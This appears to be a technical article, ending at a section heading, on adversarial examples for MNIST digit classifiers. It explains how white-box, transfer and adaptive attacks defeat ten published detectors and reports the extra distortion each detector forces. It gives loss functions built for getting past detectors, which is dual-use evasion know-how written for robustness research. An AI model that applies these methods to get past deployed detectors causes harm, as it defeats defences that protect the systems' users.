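# Evading adversarial-example detectors on MNIST: the cost in visible distortion

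## Digits, adversarial examples and how distortion is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. With handwritten digits, the attacker changes the grey levels of some pixels until a classifier that had labelled the image a 7 labels it a 1, while a person still sees a 7. One kind of defence adds a detector, which accepts an input as natural or rejects it as adversarial. An attacker who wants to get past both the classifier and the detector will often have to alter the digit more. Researchers have measured this extra distortion, largely on the MNIST dataset, and their figures range from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent and beyond.

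MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. Researchers usually train on 60,000 images and test on the other 10,000, and they scale pixel values from 0 (empty background) to 1 (a full-strength stroke). The task is easy by current standards. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used an ordinary convolutional network as their undefended classifier, and it labelled 99.4 per cent of the digits correctly.

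Such a network turns an image x into ten numbers, one for each digit, called logits and written Z(x). A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the digit with the highest probability becomes the label. If the two largest logits are 9 for "7" and 4 for "1", the label is 7, and the difference of 5 measures the network's confidence in it. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label t beforehand, which is harder because t may not be the nearest wrong label.

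### Detectors and the people who attack them

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of natural inputs it rejects. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so a defender can always raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms. Accuracy alone is therefore of little use. As Carlini and Wagner point out, a detector with 60 per cent accuracy could be very useful if it never rejects a natural image, or worthless if it rejects a great many. They say evaluations should at least report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

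The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the threshold. A detector-unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A white-box detector-aware attacker knows every parameter of both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an image that fools both. A transfer attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and attacks it with full knowledge of its parameters, relying on the fact that adversarial examples for one network often work on another.

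It makes sense to run the transfer test last, because it is informative only for a detector that stops the detector-unaware attack but not the white-box attack. If the unaware attack already succeeds, no stronger attack is needed. If the white-box attack fails, a transfer attack should fail too, since the transfer attacker has less information.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows how much an attacker can gain by taking the detector into account. Its detector, tested on heavily altered colour images, measures the distance between an image's internal features and those of natural images. With the threshold set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate, it rejected every example from an attack unaware of the detector. When the attacker added a small penalty for that distance to the quantity being minimised, the detector rejected none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99 per cent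 of the time.

### Four measures of the same change

A perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original, pixel by pixel. Its distortion is its size, and there are four common ways to compute it:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel, max|δᵢ|.

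Suppose an attacker changes all 784 pixels by 0.1, upwards on the background and downwards on the strokes. The L2 distortion is √(784 × 0.01) = √7.84 = 2.8. If the attacker instead flips only four pixels, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the L2 distortion is √4 = 2.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Four pixels flipped fully | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
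| Eight pixels flipped fully | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

A slight change to every pixel and a large change to just eight pixels can have almost the same L2 distortion, although they look nothing alike and their L∞ distortions differ tenfold. In general, L∞ only sets bounds on L2. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, L2 is at least L∞ and at most 28 times L∞, because 28 is the square root of 784. A limit of 0.3 per pixel therefore allows an L2 distortion of up to 8.4.

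The distortion figure also depends on the scale used for pixel values. Changing one pixel from black to white gives an L2 distortion of 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, but 255 on the 0-to-255 scale computers use to store grey levels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the 0-to-1 scale throughout, and acknowledge that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Strength under one measure also does not guarantee strength under another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model that resists changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

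### An attack that minimises distortion

Most of the distortion figures for MNIST detectors come from the L2 attack in the 2016 paper, or from variants of it. The attacker has an image x and a target label t, and wants the closest valid image x′ that the network labels t. Stated like that, the problem is awkward for gradient descent, the standard method of improving a solution by many small steps downhill. The label is either t or not t, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a penalty and minimise

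‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The squared distance ‖x′ − x‖₂² keeps the altered image near the original. The penalty ℓ is a margin, the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. If the attacker wants a 7 read as a 1, and the logits are 9 for "7" and 4 for "1", the margin is 5. Raising the logit for "1" or lowering the one for "7" reduces the margin, and the label switches to "1" when the margin drops below zero.

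The number κ sets how far past that point the search should go. With κ = 0, the penalty stops changing as soon as the target's score matches the highest other score. Only the distance term is then left to reduce, so descent pulls the image back towards the original until the wrong label barely holds. With a larger κ, the target has to lead by κ before the penalty stops changing, which makes the mistakes more confident but requires more distortion. Transfer attackers accept the extra distortion because an image that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may well not cross another's.

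The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label relative to staying close to the original image. If c is too small, the attack leaves the digit nearly unchanged, with its correct label. If c is too large, the early steps move toward the target label regardless of distance. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner choose c separately for each image by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps each. The smallest c that worked gave a distortion within 5 per cent of the best c's result in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent of cases.

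The penalty uses logits rather than probabilities because a confident network's probabilities hardly change near the original image but change very fast near the boundary. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is then around a million times too large by the end, and the search overshoots. The same problem comes up whenever someone adds a detector to the objective. Among the seven loss functions compared in the 2016 paper, the worst gave results about three times poorer than the best on the same network and images.

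To produce a valid image, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which keeps every value between 0 and 1. It then rounds the pixels to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file and, if rounding has undone the attack, adjusts single pixels until the wrong label returns. The attack succeeded every time on an undefended MNIST network. The mean L2 distortion was 1.76 for a random target label, 1.36 for the easiest target and 2.60 for the hardest. With random targets, the L0 version changed 16 pixels on average, and the largest change the L∞ version made to any pixel averaged 0.16.

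### Attacks inside a fixed budget

The other standard attack starts from a limit. The evaluator chooses a distortion budget ε, and the attacker may use any perturbation up to that size. Projected gradient descent became the usual method after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is close to the best that an attacker can do with gradients alone. For the L∞ measure it starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

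xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

Here L is the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on the true label y. Each step changes every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues set ε = 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. A network they trained on such examples kept more than 89 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests.

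*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) compares two attacks with different objectives. Projected gradient descent maximises the loss subject to a limit on distortion, so it does not favour smaller perturbations within that limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack subtracts a penalty for distortion from the loss and looks for the smallest change that works.

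A minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for each image, and papers report the mean or the median. A fixed-budget attack gives the share of images on which it succeeded at one ε. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that these results can't be compared directly. A mean L2 distance of 2 doesn't show how many digits can be made to fool the classifier within a distance of 1.5. If accuracy is 30 per cent at some ε, we still don't know how much further the digits still classified correctly would have to change. On MNIST, comparison is often harder still because one figure is in L2 and the other in L∞.

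Results from minimum-distortion and fixed-budget attacks can be converted into each other if they use the same distortion measure. Let d(x) be the smallest distortion that fools the network on image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network already misclassifies x. The accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, so one run of a minimum-distortion attack yields the whole curve of accuracy against ε, as Scionis and colleagues set out. To test its own attack at a fixed budget, *σ-zero* (2024) discards every perturbation above the limit. Estimating d(x) with a fixed-budget attack takes more runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests a binary search over the budget for each image, and Cinà and colleagues found that a refined form of projected gradient descent, run with such a search, is competitive with attacks designed to minimise distortion.

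The area under the accuracy curve equals the mean of d(x). The distortion ratio is the mean distortion needed with a detector divided by the mean needed without it, so it compares two such areas. This ratio can hide large differences in accuracy at particular distortion levels, because two curves can cross and still have similar areas under them.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) give a recent curve for a compact, undefended MNIST network with two convolutional layers. They ran untargeted L∞ attacks on it using projected gradient descent, with 20 steps of size 0.01, and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε.

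| Budget ε (L∞) | Accuracy, projected gradient descent | Accuracy, one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.02 | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 0.05 | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.10 | 75.1% | 84.6% |
| 0.15 | 32.5% | 60.2% |
| 0.20 | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Under projected gradient descent, accuracy falls to 50 per cent at an ε of roughly 0.13, by linear interpolation between the neighbouring points. This is close to the 2016 Carlini–Wagner result for the easiest target label, a mean L∞ distortion of 0.13, although the networks differ and the first figure is a median. Accuracy also depends heavily on the attack. At ε = 0.15, the same network classifies 32.5 per cent of the digits correctly under projected gradient descent and 60.2 per cent under the other attack. The projected gradient descent figures probably still overstate the network's robustness a little, because twenty steps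 of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.2. From a random start, the search therefore cannot always reach the far side of the allowed range when ε is large.

### What a detector does to the minimum, and to the measurement

A is the set of valid images that the classifier labels t, and B is the set of images that the detector accepts. The attacker needs the point of A closest to x or, if there is a detector, the closest point that is in both A and B. Every point in both sets is also in A, so adding a detector to an unchanged classifier can never lower the true minimum distortion, for any image and under any of the four measures. The minimum stays the same if the detector accepts the nearest adversarial example, and otherwise it rises.

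A distortion ratio is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate at which it was measured, because a detector that rejected every image would make the minimum distortion infinite but have a false alarm rate of 100 per cent. The guarantee also fails when the defender retrains the classifier, because A itself then changes. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed exact minima before and after retraining a small MNIST network on adversarial examples. The average L∞ minimum rose about fourfold, from 0.039 to 0.165, but the minimum fell in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8 per cent.

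Exact minima like these are rare because finding them is an NP-hard problem, and the network in that study had only 24 neurons in each layer. Everywhere else, researchers report the smallest perturbation their attack found, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. To measure how loose this bound is, Carlini and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten digits with nine target labels each, then used a verification program to search for the true minimum. In the cases where the program finished, the attack's L∞ distortions were on average within about 12 per cent of the optimum, though in many single cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent lower. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found that the attacks of the time sometimes overestimated the minimum drastically. They single out an older attack called DeepFool,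 which is very fast but gives poor results because it moves quickly to a wrong label without any step that keeps the altered image near the original. Software can matter as much as method. Cinà and colleagues scored two implementations of the same attack on colour images at 91 and 26 per cent of the best achievable result, a gap due mainly to one default setting.

Suppose an attack overshoots the true minimum distortion by 5 per cent on the bare classifier and by 16 per cent once a detector is part of the objective. The measured ratio is then 1.16 / 1.05, or about 1.10, even though the detector has added nothing. The ratio can also be too low, if the baseline attack is the poor one. It is usually too high, though, because the combined objective is harder to optimise, and Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was. An increase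 of 10 per cent is about the size of the attack's own error. A near doubling is harder to explain that way, but it still depends on how well someone has attacked the detector.

The baseline for most of the MNIST comparisons is 2.05, the mean L2 distortion that Carlini and Wagner measured for targeted attacks on their undefended network. Distortion of that size could change every pixel by about 0.07 or completely flip about four pixels between black and white. This baseline is 16 per cent above the 1.76 that the 2016 paper reported for the same attack on an undefended network, so a ratio is trustworthy only if both figures come from the same experiment. Transfer attacks need a separate baseline. When Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended networks on separate halves of the training data and used examples made for one to attack the other, 98 per cent succeeded, at a mean L2 of 5.1. Dividing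 the distortion of a transfer attack on a detector by 2.05 would therefore attribute to the detector a two-and-a-half-fold increase that occurs without it.

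## Second networks, principal components and blurring

The 2.05 baseline comes from a study in which Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Three of the methods train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which finds directions in the data and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. Two apply other statistical tests, one blurs the image, and one adds randomness to the network. Seven of the ten came without source code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them from the published descriptions.

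Carlini and Wagner tested each method against the same three attackers: detector-unaware, white-box and, where it could be informative, transfer. All three used the L2 attack with a target label. For the white-box attacks, they designed a loss function to suit each defence. For the transfer attacks, they distinguished defences with a separate detector, where the attacker lacks only the detector, from those where a single network both classifies and detects, so the attacker lacks both. In the second case, the fair comparison is with a transfer attack on an undefended network.

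The white-box attacker evaded every method, though kernel density and dropout uncertainty considerably raised the distortion needed on MNIST. Apart from one method built for colour images, each of the others either raised the distortion by about a tenth, gave no more protection than an ordinary convolutional network, or failed even against an attacker who ignored the method. Several methods had much better results in the papers that introduced them.

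### An extra class or a second network

The simplest idea is to train a network to recognise adversarial examples. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary classifier, generated adversarial examples against it, and gave them all an eleventh label. They then trained a new network on a mixture of two-thirds natural digits and one-third adversarial examples. Accuracy on natural digits fell from 99.2 per cent to between 98.0 and 98.8 per cent, and the network wrongly rejected about 0.5 per cent of them.

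Grosse and colleagues tested this network with two older attacks. It rejected at least 99.7 per cent of examples from the fast gradient sign method, but only 84 per cent of those from a saliency-map attack, which changes a few influential pixels. It misclassified nearly all of the rest. The first result is less impressive because the fast gradient sign method makes large changes. At the setting used in training, ε = 0.275, its L2 distortion can reach 7.7, nearly four times the 2.05 that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs.

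Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to distinguish natural images from adversarial ones. It was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They then tried to fool this detector by taking images that already fooled the classifier and perturbing them again, using the detector's gradients. The detector still rejected all of them, and Gong and colleagues concluded that it was robust.

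Their other results suggest a different explanation, that the detector had probably learned to recognise the traces of one kind of gradient step at or above a certain strength. It also rejected every natural digit they perturbed in the same way, which they did not regard as a problem. It was very sensitive to the size of the perturbation. On colour images, a detector trained at ε = 0.03 caught 99.97 per cent of adversarial examples of that size but 0.3 per cent of those at ε = 0.01, and they report similar results on MNIST. The second-round attack was therefore a poor test, because a second step of the same kind leaves more of the traces the detector had probably learned to recognise.

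Carlini and Wagner trained both defences on examples from their own, stronger attack to give them a better chance. They first tested each one on new MNIST examples from an attacker unaware of the defence. Grosse and colleagues' network detected 98.5 per cent of these and classified half of the rest correctly, while Gong and colleagues' detector caught 98 per cent.

### Joining classifier and detector

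The Carlini–Wagner attack can be applied unchanged to Grosse and colleagues' network, which has an eleventh logit for the label "adversarial". The attack's penalty already requires the target digit's logit to exceed every other logit, so an image that meets this requirement is labelled as the target digit rather than as adversarial.

With a separate detector, the attacker has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner combine them into one function G that behaves like a classifier with eleven classes. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for digit i, and let D(x) be the detector's logit, which is positive if the detector considers the image adversarial and negative if it considers it natural. Then

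G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the ten digits, and

G(x)₁₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the class "adversarial".

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 9, for the digit 7. If D(x) is 0.5, the eleventh value is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is higher than 9, so G labels the image "adversarial". If D(x) is −0.2, the eleventh value is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and G labels it "7". As long as the highest logit is positive, G outputs a digit exactly when the detector accepts the image.

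The attacker can now run the ordinary attack on G. Once the target t has the highest logit among the digits, the eleventh class's logit exceeds the target's by (D(x) + 1) · Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ₜ = D(x) · Z(x)ₜ. This difference is positive while the detector rejects the image and reaches zero at the detector's threshold. The attack therefore keeps changing the image until the detector accepts it, and then goes back to reducing distortion.

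Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear in the logits. The penalty therefore stays on roughly the same scale throughout the search, which it would not if G used the detector's output probability.

| Attack | Defence | Success rate | Mean L2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | None | – | 2.05 | – |
| White-box | Eleventh class | 100% | 2.26 | 10% |
| White-box | Separate detector | 100% | 2.31 | 13% |
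| Transfer | None | 98% | 5.1 | – |
| Transfer | Eleventh class | 98% | 5.3 | 4% |

The white-box increases are tiny. An L2 distortion of 2.05 is equivalent to fully flipping 4.2 pixels, 2.26 to flipping 5.1, and 2.31 to flipping 5.3, so either defence adds the equivalent of about one flipped pixel. Increases this small are hard to tell apart from the attack's own error. Grosse and colleagues also retrain the whole classifier when they add the eleventh class, so some of the 10 per cent increase could come from the retraining rather than from the detection.

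For the transfer attack, Carlini and Wagner repeated their split-data test with two copies of the eleven-class network. The success rate was the same as for undefended networks, and the mean distortion was slightly higher, at 5.3. They report identical results for the separate detector.

Grosse and colleagues had run their own transfer tests with the same two older attacks as before, and at most about 7 per cent of the adversarial examples fooled their network. In a footnote they acknowledge that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, and add that such attacks take more computation.

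### Principal components and the empty border

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for a statistical trace in the image itself. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the training images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. For MNIST it gives 784 directions, or components, and any digit can be written as 784 coefficients, one for each component. The detector divides each coefficient by that component's standard deviation in the training set (known as whitening), then measures the spread of the coefficients from the 700th to the last.

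On MNIST, the detector separated natural from adversarial digits perfectly. For every example made with the fast gradient sign method, the detector's score was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for natural digits. The researchers then tried to evade the detector by adding terms to the attack's loss that kept the score within one standard deviation of the natural average. This attack produced no adversarial digits. They expected that an attacker would either fail or have to make larger changes to the image.

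Carlini and Wagner attribute the gap of 10 billion standard deviations to the way MNIST was made. Its creators centred smaller images of digits on a 28 by 28 grid, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The images hardly vary along directions made up of those pixels, so these directions rank last among the principal components. The last 74 components together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set, and they make up most of the 85 that the detector uses.

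Whitening greatly magnifies any change in these directions. If a component has a variance of 10⁻³⁰, its standard deviation is 10⁻¹⁵, and a change of 0.001 along it becomes a coefficient of 10¹². An ordinary attack puts slightly positive values into the border because nothing penalises them, and the detector detects the change. On colour photographs, which have no empty border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

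An attacker who knows this can leave the border pixels at zero. The coefficient of a component made up of border pixels is a weighted sum of those pixels, so it stays the same as in the natural image, and the detector's score barely changes. The attacker can still change the image in about 710 of the 784 directions. Carlini and Wagner restricted the attack to the first k components and left all later ones unchanged, and the detector did not catch the resulting images.

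The most likely reason Hendrycks and Gimpel's own attack failed is that its loss terms were logarithms, defined only while the score stays within the allowed range. On MNIST that range is so narrow that even a very small change to the border would push the score outside it, leaving the search without a usable gradient. The failure shows how hard it was to satisfy the constraint with that method, whereas forbidding changes to the last components satisfies it automatically.

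Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already found the same weakness in a detector for a network that classifies photographs. The detector used the lowest-ranked components of a hidden layer and was more than 99 per cent accurate. They abandoned it because those components hardly affect the label, so an attacker who knows about the test can easily remove the traces it relies on.

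### Fewer components and a weak baseline

If adversarial examples depend on low-ranked components, a defender could also remove those components before classifying the image. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. They train a classifier on only the first K components, which makes the classifier itself harder to fool without separately testing whether an image is natural.

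The reasoning is clearest for a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the coefficients. A component with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight of 100 to have as much influence on natural images as a component with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1. But an attacker isn't limited to natural variation, and moving the image by 0.1 along the low-variance component shifts the output by 10, while the same move along the other shifts it by only 0.1. Removing the low-variance components loses a little information, but it also removes the directions in which an attacker can change the output most with a small change to the image.

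The gains Bhagoji and colleagues measured on MNIST varied widely between classifiers. For a linear support vector machine, keeping 80 components raised the L2 distortion needed to fool it on half the digits from 0.16 to 0.95 and lowered accuracy from 91.5 to 90.6 per cent. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, keeping 40 components raised the distortion by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, depending on the success rate used for the comparison. For a convolutional network, they found only a marginal improvement.

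Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the fully connected network, keeping between 9 and 784 principal components. Accuracy suffered below 25 components. The version with 25 was the hardest to attack, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept all 784. It was still easier to attack than almost any undefended standard convolutional network, and it was less accurate, at about 97 per cent against 99.5 per cent.

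Bhagoji and colleagues' own figures suggest the same. With 40 components, the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack fooled their fully connected network on 29.5 per cent of digits within an L2 distance of 1.0 and on 63.8 per cent within 1.5. Interpolating between these gives a median distance of about 1.3. The 2016 Carlini–Wagner paper reported a mean of 1.36 for the easiest target label on an undefended convolutional network. A median and a mean are only roughly comparable, but the defence seems to have made a weak network about as robust as a common undefended one.

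Fully connected and convolutional networks differ in many ways, so comparing the two directly does not rule out that removing components might help if the architecture stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues had described but not adopted. It reduces each image to its first K components, converts it back into a 28 by 28 image, and passes that to a convolutional network. With at least 25 components, this network was 99 per cent accurate, but it was no harder to attack than a convolutional network trained on the original images.

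So the threefold gain is real, but only relative to a classifier that nobody concerned about attacks on MNIST would choose. The baseline should be the best undefended system available to the defender. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector does not increase the distortion needed to attack a convolutional network, because adversarial examples confined to the leading components evade it and require no more distortion than ordinary ones.

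### Hidden layers and batches of images

Two other methods failed on MNIST even against an attack that was not designed to evade them. Li and Li's final detector computed statistics of the outputs of successive convolutional layers, including principal component coefficients, and trained a linear classifier on each layer in turn. On photographs, the first classifier could accept more than 80 per cent of natural images without accepting any adversarial ones. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the detector on MNIST examples from their own attack, the first classifier detected only 62 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate of 37 per cent.

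Carlini and Wagner report a false alarm rate of 92 per cent for the whole sequence of classifiers. That figure depends on how the stages are combined. They describe a system that accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, so false alarms accumulate. Li and Li describe one that accepts an image as soon as any stage classifies it as natural, which keeps false alarms down but lets more adversarial examples through. The first stage is too weak for either rule to produce a good detector.

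The other method tests batches of images. Grosse and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of samples are, to test whether a batch came from the same distribution as natural digits. They compared this distance with the distances obtained after repeatedly shuffling images between the two sets. A batch of 50 examples was enough to reliably detect the fast gradient sign method, and a batch of 100 was enough for the saliency-map attack. With 100 examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the test found no significant difference.

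There were signs of this in Grosse and colleagues' earlier measurements. The discrepancy between ordinary training and test digits was 0.105. It rose to 0.603 for the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.275, but only to 0.14 for the saliency-map attack, which changed about 20 pixels per image. An attack designed to keep distortion small could be expected to raise the discrepancy even less.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Gao, Liu and colleagues later made such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They replaced the earlier test's simple similarity function with one based on a deep network, tuned the test to be as sensitive as possible, and allowed for possible dependence between adversarial examples in a batch. The modified test distinguished adversarial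 data from natural data, so the original failure was partly due to that version of the test. But a test on batches doesn't identify which image to reject, so it sets no minimum distortion for a single altered digit.

### Blurring and the uninformed attacker

Li and Li also tried blurring each image before classifying it, by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. On photographs altered to fool a network, this raised top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's top five) from almost zero to 73 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 86.5 per cent. They called the experiment "overly simplistic" and meant it mainly to show how easily some perturbations cancel out.

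Averaging works because many perturbations vary sharply from one pixel to the next. If one pixel goes up by 0.1 and its neighbour goes down by 0.1, the two changes largely cancel. A single flipped pixel becomes a faint patch of nine pixels, each changed by one-ninth as much.

On MNIST, blurring removed 80 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner examples, which had a mean L2 distortion of 2.05. An attacker who does not know about the blur can still succeed by making the examples more confident, but this takes about three times the distortion. That would be an L2 distortion of around 6, equivalent to flipping nearly 40 pixels instead of four. Against this attacker, blurring is among the best of the ten methods.

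A white-box attacker treats the blur as part of the network. Averaging over 3 by 3 squares is a convolution with fixed weights, so the blur and the classifier together form a convolutional network with one extra layer, F′(x) = F(blur(x)). Gradients pass through that layer like any other, and the attacker can use them to search for changes that survive averaging. When Carlini and Wagner ran this attack, the mean distortion was no higher than without the blur.

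Bhagoji and colleagues found the same gap between attackers. For their linear classifier with 80 components, the defence increased the distortion needed to cause 60 per cent errors by a factor of 25 when the attacker prepared the examples on the undefended classifier, and by a factor of six when the attacker knew about the defence. Only the sixfold increase describes how far the nearest adversarial example has moved.

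The larger distortion figures mostly reflect how easily a minimum-distortion example fails when the network changes at all. Blurring triples the required distortion, which is only slightly more than the two-and-a-half-fold increase needed for transfer between two undefended networks.

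## Kernel density and dropout uncertainty

Two of the ten methods nearly doubled the distortion that a white-box attacker needed on MNIST. Both came from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), and both compute a score from the classifier itself. Kernel density compares the network's internal representation of an image with its representations of real digits that have the same label. Dropout uncertainty measures how much the network's answers vary when random parts of it are missing.

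Both scores are based on the idea that real digits occupy a small region of the space of all 784-pixel images, and that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image out of that region. A 7 that the network reads as a 1 may lie far from the real 1s, in which case its density should be low. Feinman and colleagues hoped to use uncertainty to detect images that lie too close to the real 1s to be caught by their density.

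They tested the scores on a convolutional network that labelled 98.7 per cent of natural MNIST digits correctly. They attacked it in five ways, with mean L2 distortions from 2.62 to 6.22, and trained a simple classifier on the two scores to separate adversarial digits from harmless ones. None of the attacks took this detector into account. The harmless set included digits with random noise of matching size, so the detector could not succeed merely by spotting noise. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless image. The two scores together gave an AUC of 92.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

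One of the five results already suggested a weakness. An iterative attack that stopped as soon as the label changed had a mean distortion of 2.62, and 99.2 per cent of its examples had higher uncertainty than the original digits. When the same attack ran well past that point, mean distortion rose to 5.37 and the share of examples with higher uncertainty fell to 60.7 per cent. The AUC for the two scores combined fell from 97.2 to 82.1 per cent. An attacker who did not know about the detector could therefore make it less effective by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, with about twice the distortion.

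### The density score

Let φ(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x. If the network labels x as t, and X_t is the set of training images with that label, the density score is

K(x) = (1/|X_t|) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in X_t.

The detector rejects x if K(x) is below a threshold. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A training image at distance σ from x adds 0.37 to the sum, one at 2σ adds 0.018, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. If σ is too small, natural digits that fall between training images can get low scores. If σ is too large, regions that the detector needs to tell apart get similar scores.

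Feinman and colleagues used the last hidden layer because they expected the classes to have a simpler arrangement in deeper layers than in the raw pixels. They followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack and found that the density for the original class fell while the density for the wrong class rose. The two curves usually crossed near the point where the label changed. A minimum-distortion example stops at about that point, before reaching the dense part of the wrong class.

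The score therefore works very well against an attacker who ignores it. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 99.4 per cent for kernel density against the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST. Setting the same attack to produce more confident mistakes (κ = 10) increased the distortion by 59 per cent and reduced the AUC to 91.1 per cent.

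### An attack with a density target

For the white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to their usual objective and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − η , 0 ).

Here ℓ is the margin penalty for the target label, as before, and η is the median of −log K over the training images. The new penalty is positive while the image's density is below the training median, and zero once the density reaches it. The penalty uses the logarithm of the density for the same reason that the original attack uses logits. Density falls exponentially with squared distance, so the raw score can change by many orders of magnitude during the search. Its logarithm changes roughly in proportion to the squared distance from the nearest training images, which gives gradient descent a usable slope.

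The attack runs in two phases. It first uses the ordinary loss to find an image that the classifier labels t, then continues from that image with the density penalty included. Starting the second phase after the label has changed avoids a sudden drop in density, because the detector compares an image only with training images of its current label. An unaltered 7 has a high density among the 7s, so the detector does not flag it. Once its label changes to "1", the detector compares it with the 1s, where its density is much lower.

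The attack evaded the detector at a mean L2 distortion of 3.81, which is 1.86 times the 2.05 needed without the detector. Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice the changes at a distortion of about 3.81. That is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about 0.14, or to fully flipping 14 or 15 pixels, about three and a half times as many as at 2.05.

The density target was stricter than it needed to be. A detector that rejected everything below the training median would reject about half of all natural digits, which no defender would accept. A threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate accepts every image that the median threshold accepts, and many more. The minimum distortion at that threshold can't be higher than at the median and is probably lower, so 3.81 probably overstates the distortion needed to evade a usable detector, even if the search found the true minimum.

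### Why density costs more than a second network

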